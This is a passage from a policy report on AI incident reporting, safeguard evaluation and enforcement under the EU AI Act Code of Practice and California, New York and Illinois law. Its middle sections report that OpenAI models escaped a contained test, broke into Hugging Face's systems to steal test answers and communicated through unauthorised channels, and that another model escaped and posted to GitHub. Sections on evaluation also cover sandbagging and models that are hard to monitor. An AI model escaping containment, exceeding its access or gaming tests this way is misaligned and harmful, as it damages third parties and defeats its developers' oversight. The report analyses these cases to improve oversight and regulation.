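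The developer must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. An incident is resolved once the developer has repaired the harm where possible and has assessed and mitigated the related systemic risks. The final report is due within 60 days of resolution. The developer must keep its records for at least five years.

### The American deadlines

Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) lists only four items for a report: the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Amending the report later is optional.

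New York and Illinois keep the 24-hour rule but shorten the ordinary deadline to 72 hours. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe that one has. The report goes to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires a report to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general.

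These states will therefore hear of most incidents sooner than the AI Office, but they will learn much less about the causes.

### A breach discovered on 1 March

Suppose a developer that has signed the Code learns on 1 March 2027 that one of its agents broke into a software company's network and copied customer records. The developer resolves the incident on 20 April.

| Due by | Recipient | What the developer sends |
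|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Police or another suitable authority in California | A warning, if this is a critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| 6 March | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | First report |
| 16 March | California's Office of Emergency Services | Short report, if this is a critical safety incident |
| 3 April | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Update, including whatever the developer knows about the cause |
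| 19 June | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Final report with the root cause and any failed safeguard |

Reports to New York and Illinois would be due by 4 March, under the same condition as the report to California. If the agent had seriously and irreversibly disrupted a power grid, the first European report would be due on 3 March. The developer would also have to consider whether the incident calls for a new risk assessment.

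On these facts, the developer would probably not have to report anything to California, because nobody was hurt and the damage would almost certainly be far below $1 billion. Even the 24-hour rule applies only to an event that already counts as a critical safety incident, so read literally, it may not cover a hacked hospital whose patients are in danger but not yet injured.

### What counts as an incident

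Article 3(49) of the AI Act, as quoted by DLA Piper (2025), defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of these results:

- a death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of EU-law obligations intended to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

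DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. The Act also doesn't list cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. Although the Code sets a deadline for reporting them, its glossary gives the Act's definitions priority. Many serious breaches would qualify anyway, for instance because they expose personal data or damage property. But if someone stole a model's parameters and had not yet used them, the developer could argue that no serious incident had occurred, even though the Code explicitly mentions such theft.

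SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a model's parameters, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
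- a model's use of "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

New York and Illinois use the same definition. The European definition covers far more kinds of harm, and a single death is enough to meet it. In California, if someone poisoned one person with a chatbot's help, the death would not count as an incident unless it involved a loss of control or tampering with the model's parameters. But California's deception category is broader than anything in the European definition in one respect, because it requires no harm.

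According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments to SB 53 limited certain categories of reportable incidents to those that actually cause harm. This fits poorly with the legislature's findings in the Act, which describe prompt reports as a way to respond when a model's new abilities "may pose a threat to the public".

The Code also defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". Commitment 9 doesn't require a report for a near miss. But when a developer reports a serious incident, it should include data on any near misses that are probably connected to it. A near miss can also be a reason to update the Model Report. The AI Office may therefore learn of a near miss eventually, but none of the deadlines in the table apply.

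### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models ran with reduced safeguards in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they got around the environment's controls, compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and gained access to Hugging Face's systems. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the models were trying to get the answers to the test. Apparently nobody had instructed them to attack anyone.

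The public first heard of the break-in from the victim, Hugging Face, which announced on 16 July that it had detected a breach carried out from start to finish by an autonomous AI agent. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible and called the breach an "unprecedented cyber incident", as Fatimah (2026) reports in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a model that OpenAI had not released.

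Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Others wanted much more information, and Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. OpenAI published its account on 26 August, attributing the incident mainly to the unreleased model.

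Five weeks is reasonable for a careful investigation, but OpenAI chose both the date and the contents. Under Commitment 9, if OpenAI had learned of its models' role on 16 July, it would have had to send the AI Office a first report by 21 July, the day of its public announcement.

Axios also mentions a separate case that OpenAI had described on 20 July. The company paused a pre-release model that had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. If the post did no serious harm, this was at most a near miss, and Commitment 9 did not require a report.

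### Why SB 53 did not cover it

Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the Hugging Face incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. Three of the law's four categories of reportable incident require physical injury or enormous damage, so only the fourth, deception, could have applied.

Arnold and Llerena check the incident against each element of that category. The models bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which might count as deceiving the developer. But they might instead have used every available means without hiding anything. The exception for tests designed to elicit deception probably didn't apply, since OpenAI was testing hacking ability and had not planned an attack on a real company. The increase in catastrophic risk is the hardest element to establish, because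 the incident injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

OpenAI disclosed in August, after this analysis, that the models had communicated through unauthorised channels, which slightly strengthens the case for deception. The last element is also arguable. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and the models had just carried one out, though on a much smaller scale than the law is meant to address. California's reading is defensible, but a stricter official could have reached the opposite conclusion.

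SB 53's author, state senator Scott Wiener, thinks Governor Newsom made a mistake in vetoing the broader S.B. 1047 and signing this law instead.

### Why the EU might not hear of the next one

OpenAI notified the AI Office of the incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) finds that it was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

It is unsettled whether the Act covers unreleased models. The Act exempts research and testing, except for tests in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) points out that it's unclear what happens when a model escapes from a supposedly contained test. Zhang Ying (2026), writing in the Chinese *Internet Law Review*, argues that the Act's definitions tie incident reporting, like developers' other duties, to placing a model on the market.

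This dispute mattered less in July than it might have, because GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement gave the duty to report a firmer basis. Arnold and Llerena describe only the other model, a research model, as unreleased. If the research model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument that it did not have to report the incident.

The severity of the harm is another source of doubt. The July models broke into another company's systems. If they had stopped after reaching the internet, the event would have been only a near miss, but it would have revealed much the same weakness in OpenAI's containment.

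A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before it has to be reported.

Even a clearly reportable incident may not be independently examined. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the EU's rules do not require an outside investigation, so the company whose safeguards failed writes the root cause analysis. The AI Office can request more information, and it did so after deciding that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered about their summer incidents were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic*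 (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

### Should developers have to report more?

Arnold and Llerena argue that reporting should depend on how much governments and the public would learn about risk from an event. The events they would include are unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced hacking or biological abilities, and failures of safety or security. Most reports could be short, and governments could reserve heavier requirements for the worst cases.

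Their best argument is that, under the state laws, a developer must decide whether a model was deceptive and whether catastrophic risk has increased before it knows whether to report. Officials often need the report to answer those questions.

Monthly summaries could keep a wider reporting duty from overwhelming officials with trivial reports. If ten developers each reported 20 near misses a week, officials would receive 10,400 reports a year. At two hours each, reading them would take 20,800 hours, the work of about 12 people. With one summary per developer each month, officials would receive 120 documents a year. At eight hours each, one person could read them all in about half a year.

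Some near misses need their own report, because a summary could hide the one event that matters. A good test would be whether a model had gained unauthorised access to any system outside the company. Applying this test requires no judgement about deception or intent, and the July incident would clearly have met it. The European Commission's draft guidance for high-risk systems limits the number of reports by making infringements of fundamental rights reportable only if they are significant and large-scale, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. That approach suits discrimination by recruitment software better than escapes, because officials may learn more from the first small escape than from the fiftieth.

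Developers may also fear that a report will be used against them. The Code's recitals state that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but a victim's lawyer who obtains the report could still use the facts in it. Developers that fail to report, however, risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, along with possible civil claims, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*.

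Legal exposure is a stronger objection to voluntary reporting than to mandatory reporting. Arnold and Llerena observe that a company that volunteers information now attracts more scrutiny than one that keeps quiet. If every developer had to report, an honest one would be at less of a disadvantage. A regulator could also penalize failures lightly when developers report them promptly, and reserve its largest fines for concealment. The rules would also need to require a minimum amount of testing, because developers could otherwise test less to avoid finding failures they would have to report.

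Leaks are a more serious danger. A root cause analysis includes the inputs that defeated a safeguard, so a stolen copy could help someone repeat the attack. All three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws, and the EU has its own confidentiality rules. The Code leaves the root cause out of the first report, but developers must add it to a later update once they know it, possibly before they have fixed the flaw. Officials could inspect the most sensitive details at the company instead of storing copies. The Illinois bill already lets developers require this of their auditors.

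Too much secrecy is also harmful, because other developers may have the same weakness. The states will publish anonymous yearly summaries, but California's first is due from January 2027, New York's from 2028 and Illinois's by 2029. Arnold and Llerena propose letting governments warn vulnerable companies directly. Such a warning could reach other developers within days, and could do little to help attackers if it described the kind of weakness and the fix but left out the inputs that exploit it.

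## What counts as evidence that safeguards work

Officials learn from an incident report that a safeguard has failed. A year without incidents is much weaker evidence that safeguards work, because nobody may have seriously tried to defeat them, or a successful attempt may have gone unnoticed. A developer therefore needs evidence from deliberate tests, and some reason to think the results will still hold months later.

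### The tests the Code requires

Appendix 3 of the Code sets the standard for evaluating models, including their safeguards. Evaluations need "high scientific and technical rigour", which the European Commission text divides into three qualities. Internal validity means the results are accurate in the test setting. External validity means they are a good guide to how the model behaves elsewhere. Reproducibility means other people can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

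Sample size is part of internal validity. Suppose testers make 300 independent attacks on a filter and all of them fail. If the filter let through 1 attack in 100, the chance of all 300 failing would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the testers can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1 in 100. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 independent attacks, all of which fail.

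External validity is harder to establish. A test of three thousand chemistry questions typed in English into a chat window is weak evidence of how well safeguards work when a user writes in another language or connects the model to a search tool. Developers can show external validity by documenting how the test differs from real use, but this only helps if the differences are small.

Testers must also draw out what the model can do, which the Code calls elicitation. At a minimum, they must match the skill of the misusers in the developer's risk scenarios and give the model the tools that customers are likely to give it. They must also minimise the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. Two employees trying prompts for an afternoon would not meet this standard if the scenario involved an experienced group working for months.

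The developer must consider whether its safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has circumvented, deactivated or subverted them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change. Laboratory tests mostly address whether a safeguard works as planned. The developer needs monitoring after release to find out whether someone has already got past it. The developer could use how long earlier safeguards lasted to forecast the likelihood of change.

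A developer can easily fail to notice that a safeguard isn't running. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company's assessment of its own models, disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that Anthropic had not noticed earlier, according to a blog commentary also titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Because of the gap, Anthropic retroactively raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low". Laboratory tests of a filter won't reveal that it isn't running on some of the traffic. To check for this, a developer could regularly send harmless messages that should trigger the filter, using every route that customers use.

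### What goes into the Model Report

Under Measure 7.2, the developer must use the Model Report to justify its judgment that the risks are acceptable, including details of its safety margins. It must also state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

These conditions are probably the most useful part of the report, because they let other people check the developer's judgement later. For example, a developer could write that its justification would fail if an expert found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in under 40 hours. Everyone would then know what to look for, whereas nobody can refute a statement that a safeguard is strong. The Code doesn't require figures like this, so a developer could write only that the justification fails if safeguards become much less effective, which would add almost nothing.

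Measure 7.3 requires the results of all relevant evaluations and an account of how testers ran and scored them. The developer must include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each evaluation. If 2% of the transcripts had a scoring error, a random sample of five would include one only about 10% of the time. The samples are therefore more useful to officials for understanding a test than for auditing it. The AI Office can ask for many more.

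The report must describe limitations. The Code gives the example that training a model on examples of bad behaviour can make later instances of that behaviour harder to spot. The developer must also outline how it plans to develop the model further and which new safeguards it plans to add over the next six months, which gives officials some basis for judging whether today's results will last.

Under Measure 7.4, the developer includes or links to any available reports by external evaluators, who keep control over the publication of their findings. The developer must also explain why it chose those evaluators or, if it used none, why it was allowed not to.

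The Code doesn't explain how to use this material to decide whether a risk is acceptable. For example, a developer might know that testers needed 30 hours to break a filter but not know whether 30 hours is enough to make the risk acceptable.

### From hours of attack to an estimate of risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes one method, which builds on the five steps in UK AISI's *Principles for Safeguard Evaluation* (February 2025). Three of the paper's six authors work at UK AISI. A developer following the five steps first specifies the attacker and the harm that its safeguards must prevent, and then describes the safeguards. It next tests them, responds to the results as conditions change, and combines the evidence into an overall argument.

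The imaginary developer in the paper offers an AI assistant that, without safeguards, could help a novice cause large-scale harm. A novice here means someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt to cause such harm takes more than two weeks. The developer wants to show that the expected harm the assistant adds is below a threshold. It uses refusal training, filters, identity checks, account bans and payments for reported jailbreaks, and it retrains its models every 24 hours on any jailbreaks it finds.

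Testers can measure how much effort it takes to evade safeguards. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and testers try to get answers to them, using any wording and taking the requests in any order. Each answer receives a score from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the assistant would be without safeguards). The results give a curve for each tester, showing the number of requests answered against the time spent evading safeguards.

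The developer measures the effect of account bans separately, because constantly banning testers would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks. When a tester does something that would get a real user banned, the developer adds a time penalty and lets the tester continue. A second team determines the size of the penalty by trying to get around the identity checks.

**Estimating the risk.** The developer puts these curves into what the paper calls an uplift model. The yearly risk in any situation is

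*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the expected damage from a successful one, *p*(*t*) is the chance that a novice who spends time *t* succeeds, and *f*(*t*) describes how much time novices are willing to spend. The uplift is the risk with the protected assistant minus the risk with no assistant at all.

Safeguards change *p*(*t*) by slowing people down. If a novice can make *Q* requests a day to an unprotected assistant, *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days. With safeguards, they take *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days, where *E*(*r*) is the time spent evading the safeguards. The novice therefore needs *E*(*r*) more days to reach the same chance of success, and fewer people persist for that long.

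Suppose 50 novices make an attempt each year, and each has a 10% chance of success if they persist for as long as the attempt takes. An attempt takes 30 days with an unprotected assistant, and evading safeguards adds another 45 days. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Situation | Days required | Novices who persist | Successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 150 | 2% | 0.1 |
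| Unprotected assistant | 30 | 40% | 2.0 |
| Protected assistant | 75 | 8% | 0.4 |
| Protected assistant after a new jailbreak cuts evasion to 10 days | 40 | 30% | 1.5 |

The protected assistant adds 0.3 successes a year. If the developer's threshold is 0.5, the developer can release it. With the new jailbreak, the assistant adds 1.4 a year, so the developer would have to act.

Testing continues after release to update the risk estimate. Testers may spend months looking for weaknesses, and they have money to buy jailbreaks on black markets, as a real novice might. If the risk is forecast to exceed the threshold, the developer must repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month.

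Clymer and colleagues check whether a month is fast enough by simulating the worst case, in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes every safeguard useless. In their example, the risk takes three months to pass the threshold because novices still need time to complete their attempts, which leaves the developer about two months to spare. They describe the one-month limit as arbitrary. It would be far too long for an attack that someone could finish in a few days, and they leave such fast threats as an open problem. Many cyberattacks are probably this fast, so the method seems better suited to biological weapons than to hacking.

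### Where the safety case is weakest

The uplift model depends on six assumptions. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some are false but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative, meaning that any error would overstate the risk.

The share of novices who would persist is the hardest number to defend. In the example above, if 16% of novices rather than 8% persisted for 75 days, the protected assistant would add 0.7 successes a year and fail the test. Experts have to guess this percentage because these novices are few and unlikely to answer a survey. The paper describes its approach as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and recommends caution when a conclusion depends heavily on the model's details.

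The simulation also assumes that a new jailbreak doesn't change how often people make attempts. But a widely shared one could attract people who would otherwise never have tried, which could make the three months much shorter.

The argument also covers only novices, so the developer must first show that the assistant couldn't raise the risk above the threshold in any other way. Anthropic couldn't easily show this for Mythos 5, since it concluded that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic would need a second safety case, with more skilled testers and different estimates of time and money.

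Another premise is that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. In 2025, the paper supported this partly by arguing that models didn't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. UK AISI has since found that the most capable models are becoming harder to monitor, so a developer would now need new evidence for this premise.

Conservative assumptions can cause false alarms by overstating risk. If a developer doubled each of its estimates of attempts, damage, persistence and the chance of success, the estimated risk would be 16 times as high. Clymer and colleagues worry that such false alarms could burden companies unnecessarily and teach them to ignore the result.

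Even so, an explicit model is better than a general statement that safeguards are strong, because someone who disagrees with the conclusion can identify the number they dispute and recalculate.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is one developer's argument of this kind. Its section on misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, contains eight main claims. These include that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July 2026.

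On 20 October, METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions during the company's publication review.

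Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

That last doubt affects how much anyone should learn from the report. Suppose someone initially sees a 20% chance that the risk is high. If an assessment would give a "low" result 95% of the time when the risk is low, but also 80% of the time when it is high, a "low" result should reduce their estimate only to about 17%.

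Anthropic left some examples out of the public version. After seeing them in the internal version, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good security reasons for withholding the examples, but someone who read only the public version would probably have trusted the monitoring too much.

Limited capability is a good reason to think a model is safe, but it may not apply to the next model. Clymer and colleagues call this argument an "inability" case, and a developer can't use it once its model has the dangerous ability. Anthropic would then have to rely on evidence about safeguards and alignment, the areas where the reviewers found its report inadequate.

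METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May about an earlier report, in which Anthropic argued in February that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample and its framing. It had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The reviewers would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion on its evidence alone, but they accepted it because of other evidence, including METR's own tests.

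METR had much greater access in the autumn and found more to question. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Greater access also produced more evidence that METR couldn't publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers. METR's earlier pilot study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies' redactions to that report removed nothing important to its conclusions, except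 where METR noted otherwise.

### External evaluators under the Code

METR's reviews mostly examined Anthropic's reasoning and evidence, whereas Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires independent external evaluators to test the model themselves, in addition to the developer's own tests. A developer can skip the external tests for a particular risk if the model is similarly safe to one it has already assessed.

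Independent evaluators must be financially, operationally and managerially independent of the developer, and must reach their conclusions free from its control. They also need expertise in the risk they are assessing, experience of testing models and good information security. The developer must give both them and its own testers adequate time, computing power and information.

Evaluators should have access, where appropriate, to the model's written reasoning, its internal activity and the version with the fewest safeguards. An evaluator who sees only the protected version can't always tell whether an answer is useless because a safeguard worked or because the model lacks the knowledge. After release, Measure 3.5 requires developers to keep giving external evaluators free access, including to the least protected version. Developers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules,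 and they normally can't delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days.

The Code also lets a developer go ahead without an external test if it can't find a qualified evaluator, provided it started looking early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then count the missing test as an added uncertainty when it judges whether the risk is acceptable.

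This exception was sensible when few organisations could do the work, but it shouldn't become routine. Suppose ten developers each release three models a year, and each model needs separate tests for four risks. At 20 business days per test, that is 2,400 days of work, or about 11 teams working all year. Nineteen organisations took part in the AI Office's July 2026 workshop on evaluators, so there may be enough testers. However, few can test for every risk, and several developers may need them in the same month. The AI Office should therefore be strict about whether a developer started its search early.

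At that workshop, the AI Office proposed a system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Participants suggested clarifications and criteria for financial and management independence. The office published its response in October and said its views were open to change.

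Scoring an evaluator's independence could be more useful than giving it a pass or fail. Developers usually have to pay for testing, so most evaluators will depend on their clients to some degree. An evaluator that gets 5% of its income from one developer can afford to lose that client, while one that gets 60% may hesitate to publish bad results.

### Evaluators inside the company

An external tester who receives a finished model can't easily find out whether its filters run on all traffic or whether staff act on alerts, but an evaluator based inside the company might be able to.

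On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants outsiders to examine the information and publish their reasoned conclusions. The update lists expertise and independence among the things evaluators need, and rules out holding shares in the company they evaluate. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture.

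The terms are better than those of the October review. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that six METR evaluators now work at Anthropic and that the company can't veto their conclusions. But it can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The same article cites Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, who thinks expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

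A month before the announcement, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic, and that the company could take away any authority METR had. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with close personal ties to a client would usually have to withdraw from the audit.

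METR called Anthropic's evidence far from adequate even though Anthropic could have vetoed the review, which is some evidence against the charge that the two are too close. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because as long as access is voluntary, the company can end it after an unwelcome report, and evaluators know this when they write.

The Code's definition of independence mentions conflict-of-interest policies but not friendships or shared offices. Both matter more for evaluators who work every day beside the staff they assess. The European AI Office could address this at the separate workshop it has arranged on embedded evaluations. Rotating evaluators between companies would be a simple precaution, as long as they could keep each company's secrets.

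### Comparing one developer with another

Even good evidence about one model may be hard to compare with evidence about another. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, finds that developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats for biological risk. One developer might report that novices with its model completed 30% more laboratory steps than novices with a search engine. Another might report that its model beat half of a group of experts on a written test. An official could not reliably tell from these results which model was more dangerous.

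According to GovAI, developers mostly evaluate the standard public version of a model and are less consistent in evaluating trusted access programmes, in which vetted customers may face fewer safeguards. GovAI also says regulators have limited information about how developers monitor, escalate and respond to new biological risks. Its nine recommendations include evaluating trusted access separately, reporting how robust safeguards are against biological misuse, and using a standard format to report how much a model helps people.

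A standard reporting format could have some of the same problems as a fixed blocking rate if developers trained their filters to do well on a known test. But developers could all report the same items, such as the testers' skill, the hours they spent and the comparison group, while the attacks stayed secret and kept changing. GovAI notes that some of its recommendations would need new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code.

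Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' safety claims about the risk of losing control of a model are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra wants outside investigators to generate new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can judge it and companies can copy each other's methods. Publication would also help outsiders notice evaluators who are incompetent or too friendly to the companies.

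The redactions in November show how difficult this is when the most informative evidence is also commercially valuable. A second team of evaluators could partly solve this problem by examining the unredacted evidence and publishing whether it reaches the same conclusion. METR took a smaller step by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know which of its conclusions they have to take on trust.

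## How regulators and outsiders judge compliance

METR can call a company's evidence inadequate, but the company can still release its model. A public authority can order the company to stop or fine it, but it usually has to show first that the company broke a rule, which is much easier with some rules than others.

### Three questions about a developer

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework that two employees will spend a week trying to jailbreak each new model. It publishes the framework, and the employees try for a week and find nothing. The developer then releases the model, which a skilled attacker can break in a day. The developer has published what it should and kept its promise, but the model's safeguards are too weak.

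A second developer promises that outside experts will attack its model for three months, but stops after ten weeks because the experts have run out of ideas. It has broken its own rule, although its model is probably much safer than the first developer's.

People who say that a developer "complies" may therefore be answering any of three questions:

- Did it publish or submit what the law requires?
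- Did it follow its own framework?
- Was that framework good enough?

Three disputes in 2026 raised different questions about compliance. In July, the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies' safety promises, argued that SpaceXAI may have broken California law by failing to publish information about its new Grok 4.5 model, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*. The Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI in September is mainly about whether the company followed its own framework. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in is mainly about whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate.

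| Law | Required documents | Following the framework | Quality of the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code | Yes | Yes, for signatories | Yes |
| California, SB 53 | Yes | Yes | Only whether it covers the required topics |
| New York, from 2027 | Yes | Yes | Much as in California |
| Illinois, from 2027 and 2028 | Yes | Yes, with a yearly outside audit | Much as in California |

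Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers to mitigate systemic risks, so a developer could follow its own weak safety framework perfectly and still break EU law. In California, the Attorney General could object to a framework that left out a required topic, but would find it harder to object to one that covered every topic and promised little.

### What the AI Office can order

If the AI Office doubted a developer's claim that its filters stop nearly all attempts to get help with biological weapons, it would probably start by talking to the developer. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues", which the office has held with developers since 2025, as the office's first tool of choice. The office planned to continue and perhaps intensify these dialogues after 2 August 2026, and to use its new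 powers where the dialogues weren't sufficient.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains the AI Office's powers in the order the office would normally use them.

1. **Information (Article 91).** The office can require the developer to hand over documents, such as its test results and Model Report.
2. **Evaluation (Article 92).** If the documents don't settle the matter, the office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code. A formal alert about systemic risk from the office's Scientific Panel can also justify an evaluation.
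3. **Measures (Article 93).** If the office finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to comply, add safeguards, restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it.

Before the second and third steps, the office may open a structured dialogue with the company. If the developer offers during the third step to fix the filters, the Commission can make that offer legally binding and close the matter. EU competition authorities often settle cases similarly. The office gets the filters fixed sooner than it would through years of litigation, but a vague commitment would achieve little even if binding.

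The Commission can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% figure is higher for any company with a turnover above €500 million, and for Alphabet, Google's parent company, it would exceed €9 billion. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for refusing information or access, but Article 101 of the Act puts those failures under the same 3% limit. The Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and let it respond, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

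### The first four months of enforcement

The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers before the office, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler found the office very cooperative until August and thinks it now expects companies to have their documents ready.

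The office also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their summer incidents. No fine or corrective order appears to have followed by early December.

Four months without a fine is weak evidence that the office is timid. Christoph compares this period with the Commission's early enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law applying to the largest platforms, and other cases followed, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. Platforms still began to take the law more seriously once the Commission started asking them detailed questions.

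Staffing is a more serious concern. The office's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Testing 30 models a year for four risks each, with four people spending 20 working days on each risk, would take 9,600 person-days. At 220 working days a year each, the unit's staff can provide only 7,920, even if they do nothing else. The office will have to choose which models to test and rely on developers' own evidence for the rest.

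Outsiders can help the AI Office choose what to investigate. The European Commission has launched a secure channel through which people who work with developers can report possible violations. An employee who knows that a filter has been off for a month could save the office a long search. A second channel is for companies that build products on someone else's model. The Scientific Panel adds 60 independent experts. Christoph cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

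Under the Commission's guidelines, the office also places more trust in companies that have signed the Code, while those that haven't can expect more requests and must give more detailed answers. This is a sensible way to save work, because signatories have already explained their methods in a common format. It also gives Meta a reason to sign. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed, so if trust meant fewer tests, the office would look least closely at some of the most capable models. It would do better to ask signatories fewer routine questions but test their models just as often.

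### The Midas Project's allegation

Under SB 53, California can seek a penalty from a large developer that fails to publish a required document or report an incident, makes misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or violates its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which depends on severity and can reach $1 million per violation.

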